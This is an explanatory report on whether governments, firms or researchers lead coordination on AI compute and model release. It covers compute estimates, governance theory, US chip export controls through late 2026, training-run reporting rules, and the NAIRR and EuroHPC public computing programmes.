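# Who drives coordination on AI compute and model release: governments, firms or researchers

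## What is coordinated, and how to tell who leads

Companies and research groups build artificial intelligence (AI) models by running very large calculations on specialised chips. The computing power this takes, known as compute, is scarce, and a few companies and countries control most of the supply. The maker of a new model also has to decide who may use it, when, and with what safeguards. Since 2019 governments, companies and researchers have all tried to set common rules for compute and model release, through export laws, shared supercomputers, signed pledges, codes of practice and industry bodies. It is often hard to tell who drives a given arrangement just from who announced it.

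### Compute and why it is scarce

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, which the training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Engineers count the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

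training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the training in about three and a half days.

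Frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, need far more compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). That would take the same single chip almost 1,600 years, or 10,000 such chips about two months. The rule of thumb also leaves out experiments, failed runs and the compute used to answer users, so it understates how much compute a developer has to own or rent.

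Few companies can supply chips in such numbers. Nvidia in the United States designs the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that TSMC depends on. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. The sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He thinks a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies. The cost of training also limits who can take part. In 2024 he estimated that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, counting only the share of the chips' working life that the run uses up, and that the cluster cost roughly ten times as much. If the trend at the time continued, a run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion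 within a decade.

Compute suits common rules because it is both scarce and comparatively easy to see, count and withhold. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the earlier judgement of Sastry and colleagues that these properties make compute the most governable part of the AI supply chain. Lawmakers have used training compute as a proxy for danger because a model's abilities often become clear only after training, when a rule may come too late. In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny; the European Union set a lower one, at 10²⁵. The proxy becomes less reliable whenever better methods produce the same abilities from less compute.

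### The range of release choices

A developer has many options for a finished model besides publishing it or keeping it secret. The main options differ in how many people can use the model and how much control the developer keeps.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The maker's own staff and systems | Everything, including telling nobody |
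| Restricted release | Chosen customers, testers or public bodies | Watch the use, tighten safeguards, withdraw access |
| General access through an app or API | Anyone who accepts the terms | The same, with many more users to watch |
| Gated weights | Approved applicants, who receive the parameters under a contract | Turn away new applicants and sue over breaches |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | Publish a newer version, but not recall the old one |

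An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on the maker's computers. A model's weights are its trained parameters. In a staged release, the maker begins with a smaller version or a narrower group of users, observes the effects, and then widens access.

A company has much less control over a model once its weights are released. It can shut down an API within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Shared expectations about release therefore matter most before the weights are out. A norm that applies only to public release also doesn't cover internal use, however capable the model is.

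Garrido-Merchán treats the choice among these options as a form of governance. He draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that software design regulates people much as law does. A developer that offers only an API doesn't need legal action to stop users from altering the weights, because users never have access to them.

### Five questions

State-led coordination, in the sense that matters here, is an arrangement that a government or intergovernmental body starts and sustains by law, money or its power to convene. In non-state-led coordination, firms, researchers or civil-society bodies start the arrangement and keep it going without needing a government to act. Plenty of real arrangements fit neither definition well, so it helps to break the matter into five questions:

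- Who started it?
- Who wrote the terms?
- Who supplied the resources (chips, money or models)?
- Who can enforce it?
- What keeps it going?

In an invented case, researchers at four universities want to train a medical language model and propose a shared cluster. Their committee writes rules that set each team's share of chip time and require a six-month hospital trial before anyone posts the weights. A cloud company lends the chips, and the science ministry pays for electricity and staff. The company administers the accounts, so only it can lock out a team that breaks the rules. The ministry's grant comes up for renewal every two years, and the cluster closes without it.

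Researchers started this arrangement and wrote its terms. The company and the ministry supplied the resources. The company can enforce the terms, and the ministry keeps the cluster running. A press release could accurately call the arrangement a scientists' initiative, a corporate donation or a national programme.

One way to tell who leads is to imagine each party leaving. If the committee resigned, the universities could appoint another. If the company took back its chips, the ministry might rent others at a price. If the ministry left and no other funder stepped in, the cluster would shut down. By this test the ministry matters most, although it wrote none of the rules. That could change in a year, for instance if a charity took over the electricity bill.

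### Theories of shared and private rule-making

Political scientists faced the same difficulty well before AI, when they studied the voluntary codes on labour, human rights and the environment that multiplied from the 1990s. In *The Governance Triangle*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) mapped such schemes on a triangle whose corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The nearer a scheme is to a corner, the larger that group's share in running it. The triangle has seven zones: three where one group dominates, three where two groups do, and one in the middle where all three share control. The NGO corner includes every non-state actor other than the firms being regulated, so university researchers would belong there.

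In a longer treatment, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) warn that any placement on the triangle is approximate, because the groups play different roles in different tasks and at different stages of a scheme's life. For example, a single point cannot show that researchers wrote the invented cluster's rules while a company enforces them. Abbott and Snidal add that no scheme is entirely private, since its members are subject to state laws.

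Abbott and Snidal also distinguish between two kinds of standards. Some, such as a common plug, become more attractive as more people adopt them, so they are largely self-enforcing. The codes that Abbott and Snidal study have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm may be better off if all comply, but each gains by breaking the code while the others follow it. An agreement among AI developers to delay risky models looks much more like the second kind, because if one company waits and its rival does not, the rival gets the customers. An agreement on a common format for safety reports would be far easier to keep.

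A state can lead without issuing orders. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) calls one method orchestration. A government or international body uses money, advice or public endorsement to enlist an outside group that already shares its goal. The group joins voluntarily. In delegation, by contrast, a principal grants authority to an agent under a contract and can take that authority back. In practice, some arrangements fall between the two, for example when a ministry has a contract it cannot realistically cancel.

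Delegation can fail because agents are capable but unwilling, as when private water suppliers neglected their pipes until cities took the service back. An orchestrator has to choose partners for their goals, and those partners may be willing but incapable. Foreign donors in post-war Kosovo, for example, supported multi-ethnic NGOs that wanted reconciliation, but the NGOs had little influence on any side because they refused to take sides. Partners can also turn away from the governments that helped them succeed. After 1992, European governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions, but two decades later many of the large banks lobbied to be supervised at European level instead. Abbott and colleagues expect orchestration to be more common among bodies with little power of their own, and where many players could block a formal decision.

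A state can also lead by threat. *Introduction. The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) uses "shadow of hierarchy" for the legislative and executive decisions that stand behind private rule-making. Roughly, an industry will regulate itself when the burden of its own rule is smaller than the burden of the law multiplied by the chance that the law is passed. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examines voluntary environmental agreements by industry in Europe and finds that the threat of legislation made firms willing to enter them.

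A credible threat of legislation does not always produce self-regulation. Meyer found that self-regulation failed in intermodal transport, in which freight moves between ships, trains and lorries, even though the industry took the European Commission's threat to legislate very seriously. The Commission, Parliament and Council also had considerable control over the private negotiations, which earlier research had named as a further condition for success.

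A company that signs an AI safety pledge while a bill is pending may do so because it fears the bill or because it is concerned about its customers, staff or reputation. The signature alone doesn't show which. The timing of the pledge and what happens to it after the bill fails are better evidence.

Users of a resource sometimes manage it with little help from either governments or owners. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 with evidence from irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and alpine meadows, some of which their users had governed successfully for centuries. Hardin had described a pasture open to everybody, whereas these communities had members and rules. Garrido-Merchán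 restates the eight conditions that Ostrom found in the institutions that lasted:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its community of users;
- rules that fit local conditions and tie what users take to what they contribute;
- a say for most of those affected in changing the rules;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them;
- penalties that grow with the offence;
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes;
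- governments that respect the users' right to organise;
- for large systems, several layers of organisation, one inside another.

The condition about changing the rules is hard for shared compute to meet. A cluster that any qualified scientist may use does not meet it if officials alone decide who qualifies.

Ostrom's theory may also not apply to compute. It concerns resources that each user depletes and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. Chip time is depleted, since an hour that one team uses is gone for the others, but a data-centre operator can easily shut out a user. Garrido-Merchán concedes this and rests his case on depletion. That seems defensible as an extension of the theory, but fishers and farmers had to cooperate partly because they could not easily exclude one another, and that reason is missing for compute.

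### Who should lead, and who already does

Three recent writers on AI governance reach different answers, partly because each starts from a different one of the five questions. Belfield is most concerned with enforcement and looks to states. He proposes four institutions. National regulators would require risk assessments before the largest training runs, audit data centres and eventually decide whether a risky model may go on the market. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise national rules and check compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that stay outside the agency's rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) backs up the IAEA. The fourth institution would be a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together.

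This plan's strength is that participants could lose access to advanced chips. These chips are hard to make and easy to withhold, so a government could refuse them to a company that trains in secret, and a group of governments could refuse them to a country that shelters such a company. Researchers and NGOs have no comparable penalty to impose. Companies could withhold chips from one another, but Belfield argues that competition pushes them to move fast and that they would bear only part of the harm they risk causing.

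Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project, his proposed partnership, comes first on five of them, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility, where private projects come first because they already exist. The plan also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous, visible clusters. Belfield says his proposals lose much of their appeal if cheaper methods or training spread over many sites undo that assumption. Firms hold most of the chips, skills and data, so the partnership would need them as willing members, and states would lead it only in a qualified sense.

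Lack of political will is a further problem. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) observes that major changes in international institutions have usually followed a crisis. When the United Nations discussed AI at its 2024 Summit of the Future, he found neither the political will nor the money for an ambitious new body.

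Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, argues that a small number of private companies largely decide for themselves what AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. He objects when writers say what "we" should do about AI, as though states and companies were a single group with the same interests. He points to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted at that summit. In it, states committed to keeping their digital laws in line with human rights but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights.

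Of the three accounts, this one best describes daily practice, and it requires no new institution. It is less convincing as an account of who leads coordination. Choosing its own release date gives a company power over its product but does not get its rivals to follow a shared rule, and Chesterman describes actors with divergent incentives and no common plan. He also says that states keep formidable powers over markets and firms, with US controls on AI chips as his main example. Companies decide a great deal, but within limits that governments can change. Chesterman does not claim that companies ought to hold this position.

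Garrido-Merchán wants the communities that produce and depend on AI resources (data, compute, models, shared tests and energy) to govern them. His main concern is who writes the rules. Owners write them in a company and legislatures write them under regulation, but in a commons most of the people who live with a rule can help change it. This gives his view a claim to legitimacy that company control and regulation have trouble matching, and Ostrom's fieldwork shows that commons can last.

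Whether they can last at the frontier of AI is much less certain. Irrigation farmers have direct access to their canal, whereas a community of AI researchers usually depends on somebody else's data centre. Garrido-Merchán calls this the compute bottleneck and acknowledges that even an exemplary data cooperative or open-model project can still need chips that only a few actors control. Public programmes such as NAIRR in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe supply some computing power, but administrators rather than users set the terms. Open weights are only a partial solution. He cites work by Widder and colleagues on nominally open models whose data and compute remain closed, so outsiders receive a model without the means to make the next one.

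Enforcement is the other gap. In his own survey of AI commons, which he offers as a qualitative map rather than a measurement, graduated penalties are among the least developed features. Most communities can expel a member who breaks the rules or takes without contributing, but they have few milder penalties, and expulsion has little effect on a large company that has already downloaded the model.

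## US controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. These controls look like the most clearly state-led attempt to coordinate compute, because officials started them and write the rules, and prosecutors can charge people who break them. But private firms design, make and sell the chips, and officials get much of their information about the trade from those firms.

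### The licence and the formula

The US controls exports of AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department list controlled goods and require a licence to export them, move them between foreign countries, or transfer them within a country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and can change the rules without advance notice or public comment.

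Licence applicants must submit a purchase order and state the total performance of the chips, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. BIS generally licenses no more than the customer has ordered. It also publishes how it will judge applications. A "presumption of denial" means officials normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" they start without that presumption.

The main test of whether a chip needs a licence is its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as follows:

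TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category.

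Nvidia's H100 is far above that threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP each. That corresponds to 500 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers (2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000).

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the US export limit on total processing performance (TPP). The H100, which has a TPP of about 16,000, is up to 6.69 times faster than the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. If that largest gap reflects peak calculating speed, the H20's TPP is roughly 2,400. This estimate, based on press figures, puts the chip at about half the limit.

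A designer could try to avoid the limit by dividing one large chip into several small ones. To prevent this, BIS also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. Cutting a chip into quarters divides its TPP by four but leaves its density unchanged. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls into the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. A chip with the H20's estimated TPP would need more than about 405 square millimetres of advanced logic circuits to stay out of that category.

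### Rules and workarounds, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first rule by citing China's progress in supercomputing and its stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 (Federal Register, 2022). Nvidia responded with chips that fell just outside the limits. A year after the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original test with a simpler one and took account of comments on the first version. The new test covered the H800, which Nvidia had been selling to China, and Nvidia then developed the H20.

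The government set the limit, but Nvidia's engineers decided what China could buy within it, and their choices prompted the next rule. Chipmakers also had formal input through their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which responded to the revised rule at BIS's request in January 2024 (*SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR*, 2024).

The 2023 rule left a large gap. It covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. The analyst Dylan Patel estimated on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, accounted for a good part of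 the new capacity.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted importing countries into three tiers. It also controlled the export of some model weights, an early step towards using export powers on a model in 2026. Nvidia attacked the rule as the product of "doomer science fiction", according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

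The new administration did not replace the rule for eighteen months. During that time, companies in Singapore and several other countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, and data centres that served Chinese customers multiplied, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Nvidia had wanted the rule gone, but that doesn't show that its lobbying was decisive, since the administration was also hostile to AI regulation in general.

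### Licences with a price: the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even its H20 chip needed an export licence. *Nvidia will stop including China in its forecasts* (Stewart and Eadicicco, 2025) reported that the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and missed another $2.5 billion in sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to allow sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump shortly before. "I don't think I changed his mind," he told reporters, according to The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*. Transformer, by contrast, reported that the reversal followed Huang's lobbying at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club.

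In August 2025 the administration offered to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reported. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, questioned whether this was legal, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). He also warned against giving the government a financial reason to grant licences.

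In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% share for the US government. The government collects its share by routing the chips through the United States and charging an import tariff before they go on to China. By the calculation above, the H200 scores about 16,000 TPP, more than three times the 4,800 line and nearly seven times the H20. Trump argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep US firms ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

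BIS turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below 21,000 TPP, and below a limit on memory speed, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the exporter has to certify that:

- US customers will not wait longer for chips because of the exports;
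- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US shipments;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent US laboratory will test samples before the chips leave.

Washington then approved far more chips than China received. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports, from congressional data, that exporters asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%. The disclosure still listed the orders as "not shipped". In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments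 remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reports wider approvals but minimal shipments.

Much of the restraint came from Beijing. Chinese buyers held back after guidance from their government, which was promoting domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that in August China let ByteDance and Tencent receive some H200s under its own import licences.

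Sales were no longer minimal by the autumn of 2026. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. The quarter's sales cannot include all of those chips, because they would then have sold for $4,000 each or less. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why.

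### Rented chips and the position in late 2026

Four months after Kessler's testimony, BIS closed much of the rental gap. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to send covered chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies from about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. A data centre may also need permission for chips it already has if it starts renting them out on this scale, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

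Under the limit of about 750 H100s, a company could still do substantial work, such as training smaller models or answering users' requests. But the chips would be poorly suited to training a frontier model, since at the working speed assumed earlier for each chip, they would take about two years to repeat GPT-4's training run.

The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and required licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those countries if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption gives US cloud companies a commercial advantage and makes them responsible for much of the checking.

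Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). BIS released the rule on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned over reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for smuggling. US intelligence officials considered the former executive a Chinese asset, but Beijing denies she was a spy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed the directors.

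That intervention makes it harder to treat the state and the company as opponents. The White House had eased the limits Nvidia disliked and helped restore its chief executive, while many members of Congress wanted the limits tightened. Within the administration, BIS did not have full discretion. It acknowledged that the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

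Congress is also trying to take some of the decisions away from the president. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, despite opposition from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. By early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed to add the act and two other measures to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

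| Bill | Main effect, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, and limit remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips |

A year earlier, Nvidia had led a campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The act would have given US customers first refusal on advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Lobbying therefore probably delayed tighter controls, though the inclusion of three bills in 2026 suggests that Nvidia's influence in Congress has since shrunk.

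Foreign governments control parts of the supply chain, and Washington both negotiates with them and pressures them. The MATCH Act would require US officials to negotiate with key allies for a period, then impose the controls beyond US borders. This could affect ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which expects about 20% of its revenue for the year to come from China. Under the November rule, chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for the easier treatment open to designers in Taiwan and many allied states, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

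Malaysia is among the countries most exposed to the rule on rented chips. In November, its trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Commerce has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The requirement could reflect US pressure, Malaysia's wish to oversee its own data centres, or both.

### What officials learn from companies

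BIS can refuse a licence, but it can't easily see where a chip goes after the first sale. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to cloud companies and data centres. Those buyers may then rent the machines to others. The government therefore relies on companies to record and check who receives the chips. Under the January 2025 rule, chip factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip belongs to the strictest category unless an approved designer vouches for its performance or the chip has few enough transistors. Under the H200 rule, BIS similarly relies on exporters' certificates but reserves the right to check them.

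The Megaspeed case shows how enforcement of the controls can go wrong. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) describes a Senate letter citing press reports that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips from June 2024. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that Commerce began investigating in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce investigators, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce maintains that it followed proper procedure. BIS did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026.

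Megaspeed denies sending chips to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had done so, but he accepted that smuggling takes place. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In March, US prosecutors charged three people with links to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, in a separate smuggling case. This is good evidence that smuggling happens but weak evidence of its scale. The $4.8 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed bought, not of chips that reached China.

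The government has tried to find out more for itself, reportedly by hiding trackers in some shipments. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. Three days before Huang's public testimony, while the Chip Security Act was under negotiation, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. The timing fits the "shadow of hierarchy", in which firms regulate themselves because they face the threat of legislation. However, if officials come to rely on that software, they will be checking Nvidia with a tool that Nvidia supplies.

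### The reporting duty for large training runs

Officials can learn something from export licences about where chips go, but little about what developers train on them. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order to obtain that information from companies in the United States. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government require information from industry. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

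Companies had to report their training plans, their measures against theft of the weights, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, had to report each cluster's location and capacity. Training GPT-4 had used about a fifth of the training threshold. At the working speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach that threshold.

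The order required companies to report information to the government, but they could start the run and release the model without official approval. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. By contrast, Trump kept the core of the chip controls, which had an established licensing system and broad support in Congress.

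### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls point to the gap between Chinese and US chip supply. In a 2025 letter to Commerce, Moolenaar cited an estimate that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would produce 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors that year, while US companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved over about six months are more than four times SMIC's estimated annual output, though this comparison is rough because it counts only one Chinese product and assumes that SMIC's output had not grown. US licensing decisions could therefore greatly change how much compute China has, if Beijing lets the chips in.

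Huang calls the controls a failure. In 2025 he said that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market from 95% to 50% and pushed China to develop its own chips faster, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Jensen Huang says U.S. chip restrictions have cut Nvidia's China market share*. He has a commercial interest in the argument, but later events lend it some support. James judged that domestic chips had already cornered the market by the time the H200 reached China in August 2026. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 also suggests that it valued its own industry above quick access to better chips. But market share doesn't measure how much compute China has, and Beijing might have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls.

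The cost to US companies is also in dispute. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues in Transformer that Nvidia has had more customers than chips since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for a buyer elsewhere. Nvidia's revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, more than double that of a year before, makes it hard to argue that the controls have badly hurt the company. Allen's argument is weaker for the H20, which Nvidia built for China and could not easily sell to anyone else when the US government blocked sales there.

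The controls have clearly made the best chips harder for Chinese companies to buy. It is much less clear how far they have slowed Chinese AI, partly because for years these companies could rent the same chips abroad. The November rule gives data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, so its effect on rentals won't be visible before 2027.

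## Public computing for researchers in the US and Europe

University researchers in the US and Europe can legally buy the chips that the US restricts for export to China, but few can afford many of them. Two public programmes try to help by offering time on shared machines. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pools computers, cloud services and models from federal agencies and companies. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a joint body of the EU and participating countries, provides supercomputers. It now also wants private consortia to build much larger sites, called AI gigafactories.

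*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, defines "public compute" as any scheme in which a government funds access to computing power for particular groups. By that definition, a scheme can be public even if companies own every machine.

### The US pilot and its donors

Congress took the first step in 2020 by ordering a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The executive order that required reports on large training runs also told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot, which NSF launched in January 2024. NAIRR continued after the order was revoked, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended an operations centre for it. It probably helped that NSF already funded research computing and could continue without the order.

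Congress has not yet passed a law establishing NAIRR. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reported in September 2026 that the pilot lacked permanent status and that senators from both parties had reintroduced a bill to establish it formally.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026). NSF kept it going and in September announced the new operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) says it will run the centre with a partner in Texas, for $35 million over five years. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), limits the centre to tasks such as coordination, training and a web portal, and bars it from acquiring or operating the main research hardware or running competitions to fund new resources. NSF will review the centre's performance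 after two years.

The computing therefore has to come from others. Federal agencies contribute supercomputers and other facilities that they already fund. In its call, NSF also counted 28 private partners, which gave computing, data, models, software licences and expertise instead of cash. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic took part. Nvidia's contribution includes technical help and access to its DGX systems, which are servers built around its AI chips (Morano, 2026, *NAIRR Program Drives U.S. Research with NVIDIA AI Power*).

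The number of partners doesn't show how much of NAIRR's capacity is private, because a company that lends a thousand chips and one that offers a software licence each count once. But the companies clearly have some say over what they give, since NSF's call describes their technical representatives as "directly involved" in allocating it. They also have a forum for sharing practices and giving NSF feedback.

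It is still reasonable to call NAIRR state-led. The government started it, NSF and other agencies set its goals, and NSF pays for the staff and portal that link its parts. Researchers would lose some of the best machines if Nvidia left, but they could still apply for federal ones. Without NSF, the companies could return to their own academic programmes, each with separate rules. This is close to orchestration, since the companies take part voluntarily. NSF can stop funding the operations centre if the centre performs badly, but it has no comparable power over a company that stops donating.

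The pilot has grown quickly, reaching more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* later reported totals of over 500 research projects and 5,000 students, and by September 2026 NSF counted over 800 projects. These figures suggest strong demand, but they cover only the projects that received support. To compare demand with supply, one would also need to know how many applicants NAIRR turned away and how much computing time the others requested and received.

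Other federal money may ease the shortage. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, nearly three times the operations centre's budget. In July the White House had pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science. However, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, so some of the new AI funding could come at the expense of other science.

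### From AI Factories to gigafactories

Europe's programme has a firmer legal basis than its US counterpart. EuroHPC dates from 2018 and operates under an EU regulation that member governments adopted in 2021 and amended in January 2026. The amendment, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), allows EuroHPC up to €4.12 billion from the EU budget, which participating countries must at least match. The money pays for quantum technology and conventional scientific computing as well as AI.

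EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers, which it owns or co-owns, at national computing centres. It also oversees 19 AI Factories, which combine AI-ready supercomputers with expert support, and 13 smaller "antennas". Both offer free help to start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

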